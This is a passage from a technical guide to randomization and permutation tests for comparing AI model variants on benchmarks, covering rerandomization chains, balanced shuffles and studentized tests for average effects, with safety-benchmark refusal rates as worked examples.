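A chain must run for many steps before its distribution is close to $\pi$, and the exact version starts a new chain after every rejection. The practical version runs a single chain, applies the acceptance step as it goes, and stops at the first split that passes. To generate 100 splits of 250 units with five covariates, Lu and colleagues needed 782 seconds using the exact version with chains of 1,000 steps, 8,118 seconds with chains of 10,000 steps, and 3.4 seconds using the practical version. The estimates had similar mean squared errors in all three cases.

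Their theorem covers a procedure in between. The chain runs for $L$ steps without checks (the burn-in), then checks the current split every $s$ steps. To simplify the proof, the chain also does nothing at half of its steps on average. The theorem guarantees that if $L$ and $s$ are large enough, the output is within a total variation distance $\eta$ of equal probabilities. The gap between checks matters because a failed check distorts the distribution, since the runs that continue are disproportionately at splits that were likely to fail.

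The required size of $s$ depends on the spectral gap $g$, which measures how quickly the influence of the chain's starting point fades. If a check succeeds 1% of the time in the long run and $\eta$ is 0.05, the conditions require about $5.7/g$ steps between checks. For 600 items in equal arms, $1/g$ would be 300 if every swap went ahead, so the checks would be about 1,700 steps apart. Refused swaps would usually increase that spacing, and $g$ is hard to calculate for a real benchmark.

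The fast version has no burn-in and no gap between checks, and Lu and colleagues give no bound for it. They suggest that it has an implicit burn-in, because acceptance is so rare that the chain should have time to converge before it stops.

This explanation has a difficulty at the recommended temperature. Let $A$ be the number of acceptable splits. With $p$ continuous covariates, about a fraction $(m/a)^{p/2}$ of them have a distance below $m$, so the best-balanced split has a distance of about $aA^{-2/p}$. Under $\pi$, the chance that a check succeeds is $A a^{-1/T}$ divided by the sum of $M^{-1/T}$ over all splits. That sum is at least as large as its biggest term, so the chance is at most about

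$$A \cdot A^{-2/(pT)} = A^{-1/9} \quad\text{when } T = 1.8/p.$$

An experiment with 600 items and an acceptance probability of 0.001 has more than $10^{176}$ acceptable splits, so the chance is below $10^{-19}$. A chain that had converged would spend nearly all its time at a few exceptionally well-balanced splits and almost never pass the check. A run that finishes in a fraction of a second must have stopped long before converging.

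The output could still be close to uniform, because the chain may visit ordinary acceptable splits in the right proportions well before it finds the extreme ones. The published timings of the exact version are only partly consistent with this explanation. With two covariates, making the chains ten times as long multiplied the time needed to produce 100 splits by 43 for 250 units and by 18 for 500 units, which would be expected if longer chains passed the check less often. With five covariates, the time increased close to tenfold.

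### Checking only after a swap

As printed, the fast version also departs from the theorem by applying the acceptance step only after the chain makes a swap. It skips this step when the chain stays where it is instead of making a proposed swap.

This matters because $\pi$ is the chain's long-run distribution over all steps, including those on which the chain stays put. *Jump Markov Chains and Rejection-Free Metropolis Algorithms* (2019) shows that when only the moves are counted, the distribution is proportional to $\alpha(z)\pi(z)$, where $\alpha(z)$ is the escape probability, the chance that the chain leaves $z$ on its next step. The chain stays at $z$ for $1/\alpha(z)$ steps on average, and counting each visit once drops that factor. After the acceptance step, the probability of each acceptable split is therefore proportional to $\alpha(z)$, not constant. The chain is less likely to leave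 a well-balanced split, since most swaps would worsen the balance, so these splits come up too rarely.

For the six prompts, the escape probability is 0.38 for a split with a difference of 1 and 0.76 for one with a difference of 3. The exact probabilities for the fast version without burn-in are as follows.

| Difference in difficulty sums | Number of splits | Target probability of each | Check at every step | Check only after a swap |
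|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 11.4% |

In larger experiments, a single swap changes $M$ less, and the effect is smaller. With 600 items, seven roughly normal covariates and a threshold of 0.60, the escape probability is about 0.61 at the threshold and 0.48 at half the threshold. A split at half the threshold would be about a fifth less likely than one at the threshold, but only about 9% of acceptable splits are that close to balance or closer. With two covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.001, a split at half the threshold would be about two fifths less likely than one at the threshold, and half of acceptable splits have a distance below half the threshold.

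The remedy is to check the current split at every step, even when the chain has not moved. This takes almost no extra computation because $M$ is already known. *Adaptive Importance Tempering* (2026) describes an equivalent correction, which recovers the original chain by recording how many steps the chain spends at each state. Both corrections still require the burn-in.

### Why matching distances do not prove equal probabilities

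Lu and colleagues checked for uniformity by comparing the Mahalanobis distances of the splits with those from redrawing. Ordinary pair-switching often failed this test, but with the fast version most p-values were above 0.05. In larger experiments, where redrawing would take too long, they compared the distances with the chi-square distribution cut off at $a$ and again found a good match.

A mismatch in these tests would show that the splits are not equally likely. A match is weaker evidence, because the tests can't detect differences in probability between splits with the same $M$. In the eight-prompt example, all eight acceptable splits have a distance of exactly 0, so any procedure that produces only those splits passes. Ordinary pair-switching would pass even though it gives some of them a probability of 9.0% and others 14.7%.

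A more direct check is to list every acceptable split of a small benchmark and count how often the program produces each one. For a large benchmark, the developer can set a threshold loose enough for redrawing to be practical and compare how often pairs of similar items share an arm under the two methods. This comparison tests only some consequences of uniformity.

### When equal probabilities matter

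Lu and colleagues argue that earlier fast methods lose the theoretical basis of rerandomization because they don't sample uniformly. Zhu and Liu prove that their randomization test for ordinary pair-switching is valid. Both claims are right, but they concern different kinds of inference.

A randomization test requires only that each accepted split enter the reference distribution with its correct probability, as Goldstein and colleagues also note. Rerunning the fast version's code meets this requirement even when the splits are far from equally likely, so the missing bound and the skipped checks do not affect the test's validity.

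The published large-sample intervals rely on equal probabilities. If the splits are only nearly equally likely, the intervals are probably still close to correct, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In simulations with ten correlated covariates, Ribeiro Junior and Branson compared redrawing with ordinary pair-switching and a method based on integer programming, neither of which is designed to sample uniformly. Precision, power and the agreement between estimators were essentially the same for all three, which is reassuring for the settings they simulated.

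There is also a way to get an interval without equal probabilities, if the developer is willing to assume that the effect is the same for every item. Zhu and Liu found a shortcut for calculating it. Compare the actual split with one reference split, and let $k$ be the number of items that the reference split moves from the variant to the control. The same number move the other way. The reference result equals the actual one when the assumed effect is

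$$\theta_b = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{\text{variant} \to \text{control}} Y_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{control} \to \text{variant}} Y_i\right).$$

With 999 reference splits, a 95% interval runs from the 25th smallest of these values to the 25th largest. Zhu and Liu's program took about 0.02 seconds for this step, compared with 0.6 seconds for a numerical search.

### Speed and precision

Lu and colleagues timed the fast version on the Canadian STAR trial, with 974 students, and on the trial of the drug reserpine, with 20 treated patients and 10 controls. The table gives the time in seconds for 10,000 splits at an acceptance probability of 0.001.

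| Trial | Covariates | Redrawing | Ordinary pair-switching | Fast version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserpine | 8 | 22.7 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| STAR | 5 | 193.7 | 1.28 | 3.63 |

The new method was about 50 times faster than redrawing in both trials, though slower than ordinary pair-switching. On STAR, it took 2.95 seconds with a threshold strict enough to remove 99% of the imbalance, less than with the looser threshold in the table. This is probably because the chain tends towards very well-balanced splits, and a lower $a$ makes it easier for those splits to pass the check.

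In simulations with 50 to 3,000 units and 2 to 25 covariates, Lu and colleagues again removed 99% of the imbalance. The mean squared error of the estimated effect averaged 79% of its value under a plain draw when the covariates explained 20% of the variance, 50% when they explained half, and 21% when they explained 80%. These figures are almost exactly what perfect balance would give. In the same three cases, confidence intervals averaged 88%, 69% and 45% of their length under a plain draw, with coverage near 95%.

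When the covariates explained half the variance, the new method's error was on average 8% lower than with redrawing and 5% lower than with ordinary pair-switching. But the three methods used different thresholds. The acceptance probability was always 0.1% for redrawing and 0.001% for pair-switching, while for the new method it ranged from about 2% with two covariates to far below one in a billion with 25. The advantage over pair-switching was clearest with 25 covariates, where the new method's error was 11% to 23% lower and its threshold was much stricter. The gain therefore probably comes from the threshold, and doesn't show that making accepted splits equally likely makes estimates more precise.

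The method also works with measures of imbalance other than the Mahalanobis distance, because the derivation uses only the value of $M$. Lu and colleagues tried one that gives more weight to covariates more strongly related to the outcome. Drawing 1,000 splits of 1,000 units took 170 seconds by swapping pairs and 1,876 seconds by redrawing.

### The Gram-Schmidt walk

The simulations also included a method with no threshold, which Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design*. Every item starts at 0, halfway between the control at −1 and the variant at +1. At each step, the algorithm moves several undecided items at once, in a direction that disturbs the covariate balance as little as possible, until at least one of them reaches −1 or +1 and stays there. It chooses at random between moving forwards and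 backwards along that direction, with probabilities that make the average movement zero. Each item therefore has a probability of 1/2 of ending up in each arm. The walk ends after at most $n$ steps.

A setting $\phi$ between 0 and 1 controls how random the splits are. At 1, the walk assigns each item by a separate coin toss, and lower values give better balance. Balance is risky because any design that makes the estimate more precise for some patterns of outcomes must make it less precise for others. Harshaw and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is never more than $1/\phi$ times its worst value under coin tosses. They advise against setting $\phi$ below $1 - R^2$.

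Lu and colleagues set $\phi$ to 0.1, which by that rule suits covariates that explain at least 90% of the variance. At every $R^2$ they tried, the walk's average errors were within about 1% of their method's. Their method was typically four times faster than the walk, and its intervals were 3% to 11% shorter. The walk doesn't fix the size of each arm, so they left it out of the two real trials, which had unequal arms.

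Splits from the walk are not equally likely either, and there is no acceptable set from which to draw reference splits. A developer who uses the walk can still get a valid randomization test by rerunning it with the same covariates and the same $\phi$ to generate the reference splits.

### When exact balance is possible

The derivation of $\pi$ divides by $M$, so it assumes that $M$ is never 0. That is almost always true with continuous covariates, and the simulations used only normal covariates. But many benchmarks have only categorical covariates, such as topic, language and question format, and some splits can balance these exactly, which makes $M = 0$.

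At an exactly balanced split, $M = 0$, so the printed algorithm accepts the split with probability $(0/a)^{1/T} = 0$ and moves to a less balanced split with probability $(0/M^*)^{1/T} = 0$. A swap to another exactly balanced split involves 0/0, which is undefined. So the program either runs forever or stops with an error. The proof of convergence also fails, because it needs every swap to have a positive probability.

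The safety benchmark has 100 outright and 100 disguised requests, and whether a request is disguised is the only covariate. A threshold of 0.08 lets the variant have 49, 50 or 51 outright requests. About a third of the acceptable splits have exactly 50, and the algorithm can never output them. About 18% of runs get stuck, including the roughly 11% that start exactly balanced. The others reach exact balance before they pass a check. If the developer restarts stuck runs with a new seed, her procedure produces only splits of 49 or 51, and her reference runs must do the same.

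The repair is to put a floor under the distance. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ with $0 < \varepsilon \le a$, and replace $M$ everywhere with

$$M_\varepsilon(z) = \max\{M(z), \varepsilon\}.$$

Every swap now has a positive probability. The detailed-balance argument works for any positive function of the split, so the chain converges to a distribution proportional to $M_\varepsilon^{-1/T}$. The program then accepts a split with $M \le a$ with probability $(M_\varepsilon/a)^{1/T}$. Multiplying the two gives $a^{-1/T}$ for every acceptable split, so all of them, including the exactly balanced ones, are equally likely. The floor must be in both the swap rule, so that the chain can move from exactly balanced splits to others, and the acceptance step, so that the program can accept exactly balanced splits.

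Setting $\varepsilon = a$ is the simplest choice for the exact version. In the long run, the chain is then equally likely to be at any acceptable split, and every acceptable split passes the check. This also removes the convergence problem at the recommended temperature. With continuous covariates, the long-run chance that a check succeeds rises from the tiny figure calculated above to at least 10%, because the chain no longer concentrates on the few most balanced splits.

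Setting $\varepsilon = a$ would defeat the purpose of the fast version. A chain that checks every step and accepts any acceptable split is ordinary pair-switching, with the unequal probabilities that the new method was meant to remove. With this setting, equal probabilities depend entirely on the burn-in and the gap between checks.

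## Shuffling labels after an evaluation with no recorded assignment rule

The tests described so far all reproduce the procedure that the developer used to divide the items. Sometimes an analyst has only two sets of scores, one for each model, and cannot do this because nobody recorded how the prompts were assigned to the models, or nobody randomized them. She will usually pool the scores, shuffle the model labels many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The arithmetic is the same as in a randomization test after a plain random draw, but because she knows nothing about the assignment, she has to justify the test with an assumption about the outcomes instead.

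### Cups of tea and men's heights

Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, explain the difference with two of Fisher's examples. In the tea experiment, which is a randomization test, a woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The woman then picks the four that she thinks had the milk first. There are 70 possible orders, so if she can't taste the difference, she gets all four right with probability 1/70, three with probability 16/70 and two with probability 36/70. These probabilities hold even if she has a favourite pattern of guesses, because the experimenter chose the order at random.

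Fisher's other example compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nobody assigned the men their nationality, so shuffling the nationalities does not repeat an actual assignment, and it makes sense only if the men are random samples from their countries. If the two populations also have the same distribution of heights, the 200 heights are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering has the same joint probability. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the name permutation test for this case. Such a test treats the labels as fixed and the outcomes as random, whereas a randomization test can do the reverse.

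### Repeated answers to the same prompt

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a permutation test to check whether changing the prompt or model alters a system's answers. They collect $k$ answers before the change and $k$ after it, and turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test statistic measures how much the similarities among the original answers differ from the similarities between original and new answers. To get a p-value, they pool the $2k$ answers, pick $k$ at random to serve as the originals, and recompute the statistic. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because the scores are correlated. Shuffling also saves money because it reuses existing answers.

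The assumption is that the $2k$ answers are exchangeable if the change has no effect. This is easy to defend when the change is a new model and the prompt stays the same, because the answers are independent draws from one distribution and neither batch can contain harder prompts than the other. The assumption could still fail if the provider updated the system between the two batches, or if the answers in one batch came from a single conversation. A significant result shows only that something differed between the batches, which need not be the change under study.

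An analyst who has one answer to each of 200 different prompts must also assume that the prompts each model received are like random samples from the same pool. Sign-flipping within pairs, as in FDE-Bench, avoids this assumption because both models attempt the same tasks.

### Balanced shuffles

Even when the outcomes are exchangeable, the analyst can't choose freely which shuffles to use. Southworth, Kim and Owen (2009) warned against balanced shuffles, which move exactly half of each arm's items to the other arm so that any real difference between the models cancels out. "Balanced" here refers to the original labels, not to covariates. Hemerik and Goeman (2018) report in *Exact testing with random permutations* that various papers have used balanced shuffles because of their intuitive appeal.

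Suppose a variant and a control model each answer four prompts, the eight scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.5, 7 and 8, and the test statistic is the variant's total. If the scores are exchangeable, all 70 ways of dividing them between the models are equally likely. A balanced shuffle swaps two of the variant's scores for two of the control's, and there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to do this. Including the observed labels, that makes 37 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/37, or 0.027.

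The test gives this p-value when every exchange lowers the variant's total. That happens when the variant's two lowest scores add up to more than the control's two highest, which is true of three divisions.

| Variant's scores | Sum of variant's two lowest | Sum of control's two highest | p-value, balanced shuffles | p-value, all 70 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6.5, 7, 8 | 11.5 | 7 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
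| 4, 6.5, 7, 8 | 10.5 | 8 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 3, 6.5, 7, 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 0.027 | 0.043 |

A p-value of 0.027 therefore occurs with probability 3/70, or 0.043, which is 1.6 times as often as it should. At the 5% level, this test does not reject too often, because the next possible p-value is 2/37, or 0.054. At the 3% level, it rejects a true null hypothesis 4.3% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues also note that the problem with balanced shuffles is worst at low significance levels, which analysts use when they correct for many comparisons.

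The test goes wrong because it leaves out the strongest competing divisions. The division in the last row has a lower total than the other two, but the test never compares it with them, because each is one exchange away and a balanced shuffle always makes two. Each of the three divisions is therefore compared with a different list, and each has the highest total in its own list.

This can't happen if the shuffles form a group. A set of shuffles is a group if it includes leaving the data alone, the reverse of each shuffle, and the result of doing any two in a row. The analyst then gets the same list of arrangements whichever one she starts from, and under the null the observed arrangement is equally likely to be any of them. All possible shuffles form a group, and so do all shuffles within fixed categories. Balanced shuffles don't, because two in a row can amount to a single exchange, which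 isn't a balanced shuffle.

A randomization test does not require the possible splits to form a group. If the developer had drawn the actual split at random from a fixed list of 37, comparing it with those 37 would be valid. Hemerik and Goeman suggest designing experiments with more possible splits than usual, which allows smaller p-values. This raises power at very strict significance levels but lowers it at ordinary ones.

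### Undoing a random shuffle

The correction by Ramdas and colleagues, shown earlier for four scores, makes a permutation test valid for any set of shuffles, with any probabilities. The analyst chooses a distribution $q$ over shuffles without looking at the outcomes, draws one shuffle $\sigma_0$ from it, undoes that shuffle, and applies the others to the resulting hidden arrangement. The p-value is

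$$p = \sum_{\sigma} q(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}\{T(\sigma\sigma_0^{-1}y) \ge T(y)\},$$

where $y$ is the list of outcomes in its observed order and $\sigma\sigma_0^{-1}y$ is the list after undoing $\sigma_0$ and then applying $\sigma$. If there are too many shuffles to list, she draws $M$ more from $q$ and uses

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{m : T(\sigma_m\sigma_0^{-1}y) \ge T(y)\}}{M + 1}.$$

The proof writes $Y$ for the random outcomes and $W = \sigma_0^{-1}Y$ for the hidden arrangement. If the outcomes are exchangeable, $W$ has the same distribution whichever shuffle the analyst drew, so $W$ is independent of $\sigma_0$. Given $W$, the real data are $\sigma_0 W$ and the reference data are $\sigma_m W$, where $\sigma_0$ and each $\sigma_m$ are still random draws from $q$. The analyst has in effect created an experiment whose assignment distribution is $q$, and a test that uses the known assignment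 distribution is valid. Ramdas and colleagues point out that $W$ has the same role as the hub in Besag and Clifford's parallel method.

In the eight-score example, $q$ gives equal probability to the 36 balanced shuffles and to leaving the data alone. If a variant has scores 5, 6.5, 7 and 8, the p-value is still 1/37 for every draw of $\sigma_0$. With scores 4, 6.5, 7 and 8, it is 1/37 for 19 of the 37 possible draws, and with 3, 6.5, 7 and 8, for only 7. A few other divisions of the scores now give 1/37 for some draws. Over all divisions and draws, the probability of a p-value of 1/37 is exactly 1/37.

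The shuffles don't have to be independent, and can be drawn without replacement, for example, as long as the whole collection, including $\sigma_0$, is exchangeable. Pairing each random shuffle with its reverse, a standard way to make simulations less noisy, can fail if the analyst doesn't also undo a random shuffle. In an example from Ramdas and colleagues, the statistic is the sum of the first and last scores. Reversing the order doesn't change that sum, so the test counts a shuffle and its reverse as two comparisons even though they are identical. With eight scores and one such pair, the test gives a p-value of 1/3 about 48% of the time.

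### The price of the extra draw

The p-value now depends on the draw of $\sigma_0$ as well as on the data. If the variant's scores are 3, 6.5, 7 and 8, one analyst may get 0.027 and another 0.054 or 0.081. The guarantee holds only on average over $\sigma_0$, and it no longer holds if an analyst draws again after a disappointing result, so she should draw once and keep the seed. Using more shuffles doesn't remove this randomness, as *Robust distribution-free tests for the linear model* (2025) points out. That paper extends the method to regression, where it finds it unclear whether a non-uniform distribution is worth a substantially worse bound on false rejections.

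Averaging the p-value over all draws of $\sigma_0$ makes it depend only on the data, but weakens the guarantee. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the average is at most $\alpha$ with probability no more than $2\alpha$, so doubling it gives a valid p-value. For the three divisions in the table, the averages are 0.027, 0.040 and 0.053. All three exceed 0.05 after doubling, although ordinary shuffling of all eight scores gives p-values below 0.05 for each division.

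*When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* (2026) notes that undoing $\sigma_0$ makes no difference when $q$ is uniform over all shuffles. An analyst who shuffles the labels in the ordinary way can therefore skip this step. A restricted set of shuffles would be worth using only if it reduced computation or helped the test detect more real effects.

Ho (2025), in *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing*, argues that it can detect more. Ho sorts similar items into blocks and allows only swaps between selected items from different blocks and different arms, relying on the theorem of Ramdas and colleagues for validity. With arms of $n_1$ and $n_0$ items, swapping item $i$ in one arm with item $j$ in the other changes the difference in means by

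$$\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)(y_j - y_i).$$

A few swaps therefore change the difference much less than a full shuffle does. Ho concludes that the test has more power because a smaller difference is enough to reach significance.

After a few swaps, the difference in means is still close to its observed value rather than to zero. The reference distribution is narrower, but this doesn't help because the distribution shifts with the observed result. Suppose each shuffle swaps a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the items in each of two equal arms. In large samples, the repaired test has the power that ordinary shuffling would have if the effect were $2\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ times its actual size. With 100 items per arm, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a one-sided test at the 5% level, ordinary shuffling detects the effect 68% of the time, and so does swapping half of each arm.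 Swapping ten items per arm detects it 36% of the time, and swapping one detects it 11% of the time. The calculation gives no reason to expect a gain in power, though it leaves out Ho's blocks, which might recover some of the loss.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives a valid test from any set of shuffles without undoing a randomly chosen one. The test requires the shuffled statistics to be exchangeable, which is a stronger condition than exchangeable outcomes. Balanced shuffles don't satisfy it. If the 37 totals in the example were exchangeable, the observed total would be the largest at most 1/37 of the time, but it is the largest 3/70 of the time. An analyst using balanced shuffles therefore still needs $\sigma_0$.

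### When the assignment depended on difficulty

The theorem of Ramdas and colleagues allows any distribution $q$ over shuffles, but its proof requires exchangeable outcomes whatever $q$ is. The theorem does not cover every way of assigning prompts to models, because $q$ describes only how the analyst shuffles the labels afterwards.

In the earlier example, the fine-tuning has no effect, and both models refuse 90 of the 100 outright requests and 50 of the 100 disguised ones. If someone sends 65 outright and 35 disguised requests to the variant and the rest to the control, and keeps no record of why, the variant's expected refusal rate is 76% and the control's is 64%. A two-sided permutation test at the 5% level, using all possible shuffles, would find a significant difference in about 43% of such evaluations.

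Undoing a random shuffle can't fix this. The variant's arm starts with too many outright requests, and undoing $\sigma_0$ tends to move some of them to the control. The hidden arrangement therefore contains information about which shuffle the analyst undid, and the proof fails at that step. A randomization test could handle the same lopsided split, but only if the analyst knew the probability of every possible split.

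If the analyst knows which requests were outright, she can shuffle labels only among requests of the same kind. Branson and Miratrix (2018), in *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance*, describe a test of this type that Rosenbaum proposed in 1984 for studies without randomization. The test is valid here if the division was as good as random within each kind, so that the arms differed systematically only in the kinds of request they contained. If the person who divided the requests also picked out the ones that looked hard, and the data contain no measure of that, shuffling within kinds is still biased. If the prompts are still available, running all of them through both models is better than defending the assumption.

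### Comparing only splits with similar balance

An analyst may know that the split was a plain random draw and later find that one arm got harder prompts. In the six-prompt example, she could limit the comparison to splits with the same difference in difficulty. With continuous covariates, hardly any other split has exactly the same Mahalanobis distance, so she has to accept a range of distances. Branson and Miratrix study two ways of choosing that range. They also require every covariate to differ between the arms in the same direction as in the actual split, because a split that gives the variant harder prompts is not comparable with one that gives it easier prompts. With four unrelated covariates, about one split in 16 meets this requirement.

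One way to choose the range is to divide the possible distances into bins before looking at the actual split, then use only splits whose distances fall in the same bin as the actual split's. This gives a valid test, as in the six-prompt example, because every split in a bin leads to the same reference set.

The other way is to centre the range on the observed distance, for example by taking the nearest 5% of splits on either side. This seems better, since an actual split near the edge of a bin would otherwise be compared with splits mostly on one side of it. But the reference set now changes with the observed split, as it does with balanced shuffles, and the guarantee disappears. Suppose there are nine equally likely splits, and in order of their Mahalanobis distance the test statistic takes the values

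$$1,\ 9,\ 2,\ 8,\ 3,\ 7,\ 4,\ 6,\ 5.$$

If the analyst uses bins of three, one split in each bin has the highest value, so a p-value of 1/3 occurs a third of the time. Suppose she instead compares each split with its neighbour on either side, or with the nearest two splits if it is at an end of the list. The splits with values 9, 8, 7 and 6 are then each higher than the two splits they are compared with, so a p-value of 1/3 occurs four times in nine, or 44% of the time.

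Real statistics are unlikely to alternate so neatly. Branson and Miratrix simulated experiments with 100 units and four covariates, using ranges centred on the observed distance, and the test did not reject true nulls too often. They think this is partly because the range extends both above and below the observed distance. A rule that always chose less extreme splits than the observed one could produce an invalid test. The simulations suggest that the test works in similar experiments, but they don't prove it is valid, as has been done for fixed bins.

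In the same simulations, comparing only similar splits detected more real effects than using all possible splits with a simple difference in means. It did about as well as using all possible splits with a regression-adjusted difference. For a developer who knows her split was a plain random draw, the regression version is easier. It needs no bins, uses all possible splits, and is valid even if the regression model is wrong, because the design is known.

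## A model change that helps some prompts and harms others

Rejecting the sharp null hypothesis shows that changing the model affected at least one prompt. It doesn't show that the variant is better or worse on average, because a change can help some prompts and harm others. Safety evaluators usually want to know the average effect, which Ribeiro Junior and Branson describe as by far the most common target in research on rerandomization. The average null hypothesis is that the effects on individual prompts average to zero, even if some of them are not zero. When this hypothesis is true, an ordinary randomization test can still reject it far more often than the test's stated level.

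### One thousand prompts and an average effect of zero

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful prompts, and a prompt's score is the share of many repeated runs in which the model complies. The control scores 0.5 on every prompt. The fine-tuned variant never complies with 500 of the prompts and always complies with the other 500. Fine-tuning changes every prompt's score by 0.5, but the average effect is zero. The developer sends 100 randomly chosen prompts to the variant and the other 900 to the control.

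The control's average is 0.5 in every split, so the difference in means varies only with the variant's average. That is the mean of 100 scores drawn without replacement from 1,000 scores with a variance of 0.25, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}\left(1 - \frac{100}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.047.$$

The randomization test works with the 1,000 observed scores, of which 900 are 0.5 and only 100 are 0 or 1. Their variance is about 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. When the test reassigns these scores at random, the standard deviation of the difference in means is

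$$\sqrt{0.025\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{900}\right)} \approx 0.017.$$

A two-sided 5% test therefore rejects when the difference is larger than about 1.96 × 0.017 = 0.033. That is 0.69 true standard deviations, so the test rejects about 49% of the time by the normal approximation, or 46% after allowing for the difference moving in steps of 0.01. The variant looks safer than the control in half of these rejections and more dangerous in the rest. A larger benchmark divided in the same proportions would not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

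The test is still valid for the sharp null, which is false for all 1,000 prompts in this example. Every rejection correctly detects a real change, but it is a mistake to interpret that change as a difference in average safety. Neyman made a related complaint in 1935, when he called the sharp null "uninteresting and academic".

### Dividing by the right standard error

Zhao and Ding (2020), in *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect*, give general formulas for the two standard deviations. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of prompts in the variant's and the control's arms, $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ the variances of all the prompts' scores under each model, and $S_\tau^2$ the variance of the effects on individual prompts. If the average effect is zero, then in large samples $n$ times the variance of the difference in means is

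$$\frac{S_1^2}{p_1} + \frac{S_0^2}{p_0} - S_\tau^2 \quad\text{in reality, and}\quad \frac{S_1^2}{p_0} + \frac{S_0^2}{p_1} \quad\text{in the test.}$$

The test swaps the two weights because it fills both arms from the pooled scores, most of which come from the larger arm. This can make the test's variance too small when the smaller arm has the more variable scores, as in the example. With equal arms, the weights are the same, and the test's variance is at least as large as the real one.

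Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, recommend a studentized statistic, which divides the difference in means by a standard error that allows the arms to have different variances:

$$t = \frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}.$$

Here $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of the observed scores in the two arms. The analyst recalculates the standard error for every reference split. In the example it is about 0.050 for the actual split and typically about 0.017 for the reference splits, so dividing by it puts the actual and reference results on the same scale. The test remains exactly valid for the sharp null, and in large samples it also rejects a true average null no more often than its stated level. The table gives results for both statistics in the example with different arm sizes, using the normal approximation.

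| Prompts sent to the variant | True standard deviation | Standard deviation in the test | Rejections, raw difference | Rejections, studentized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 49% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 900 | 0.005 | 0.050 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The studentized test rejects less than 5% of the time because its standard error leaves out $S_\tau^2$. The analyst can't estimate that term because she never sees both outcomes for the same prompt. The term matters only if she wants the average over these 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample from a much larger pool and she wants the pool's average, the rejection rate in the first row becomes 5%. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of the field, also reports that studentizing can make the test exact in large samples when the units are a random sample.

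An ordinary t-statistic, which pools the two arms' variances, does not solve the problem because it gives the same p-value as the raw difference. The total variation in the scores is the same for every reference split, so both statistics rank the splits in the same order. Wu and Ding also show that equal arm sizes no longer keep tests based on such statistics valid when the experiment compares more than two conditions.

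Pass-or-fail scores are an exception because their variance depends only on their average, so two models with the same average also have the same variance. Wu and Ding conclude that the raw difference is then safe to use in large samples to test whether the average effect is zero. If the developer ran each prompt in the example once instead of many times, the raw test would falsely reject about 4% of the time. The problem arises with graded scores and with averages over repeated runs, which evaluators use because they are more precise.

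### Regression, and what changes after redrawing

Zhao and Ding compare twelve statistics for a randomization test. They use the plain difference in means and three regression-adjusted estimates, each in three forms: raw, divided by the classical standard error, and divided by a robust standard error, which allows unequal variances. After a plain random draw, only the four statistics with robust standard errors generally control false rejections of the null hypothesis that the average effect is zero. All twelve do if the arms are the same size or the effect is the same for every prompt.

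The most powerful of the four regresses the score on the arm, the centred covariates, and their products with the arm, which lets a covariate such as difficulty matter more for one model than for the other. The analyst refits this regression for every reference split. Zhao and Ding reject the shortcut of fitting a separate regression in each arm once and then shuffling the residuals, because it makes the test no longer exact for the sharp null. Simpler regressions, with one slope for both arms, can have less power than no adjustment.

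Studentizing alone is no longer enough to make the test valid when the developer redraws until a split meets a balance threshold. Suppose difficulty predicts the control's scores exactly, while the variant's scores have the same average and spread but are unrelated to difficulty. The developer again sends 100 of 1,000 prompts to the variant, and she balances difficulty almost perfectly. This removes only about 1% of the true variance of the difference in means, because most of that variance comes from the variant's small arm, where difficulty doesn't predict scores. In the reference splits, nine in ten scores come from the control, so balancing difficulty removes 81% of the variance. The reference distribution is therefore much too narrow, and a studentized 5% test rejects a true average null about 34% of the time, compared with 3% after a plain random draw.

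Regression adjustment for the balanced covariates corrects the test. The adjusted estimate no longer depends on the chance difference in difficulty, so restricting that difference doesn't change the estimate's distribution in large samples. In this example, the rejection rate falls to about 4%. Zhao and Ding prove that their three adjusted statistics with robust standard errors control the type I error rate after redrawing, and that the other nine in general do not. Using arms of equal size would also have prevented the problem, because the covariates would then explain the same amount of variance in reality and in the reference splits.

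Cohen and Fogarty (2020) repair the test in another way in *Gaussian Prepivoting for Finite Population Causal Inference*. For the actual split and every reference split, the analyst calculates a large-sample p-value for the average effect that accounts for the balance rule, and uses one minus this p-value as the test statistic. After a plain random draw with a single outcome, this prepivoted test gives the same result as studentizing. After redrawing, it remains exactly valid for the sharp null and controls the error for the average null in large samples.

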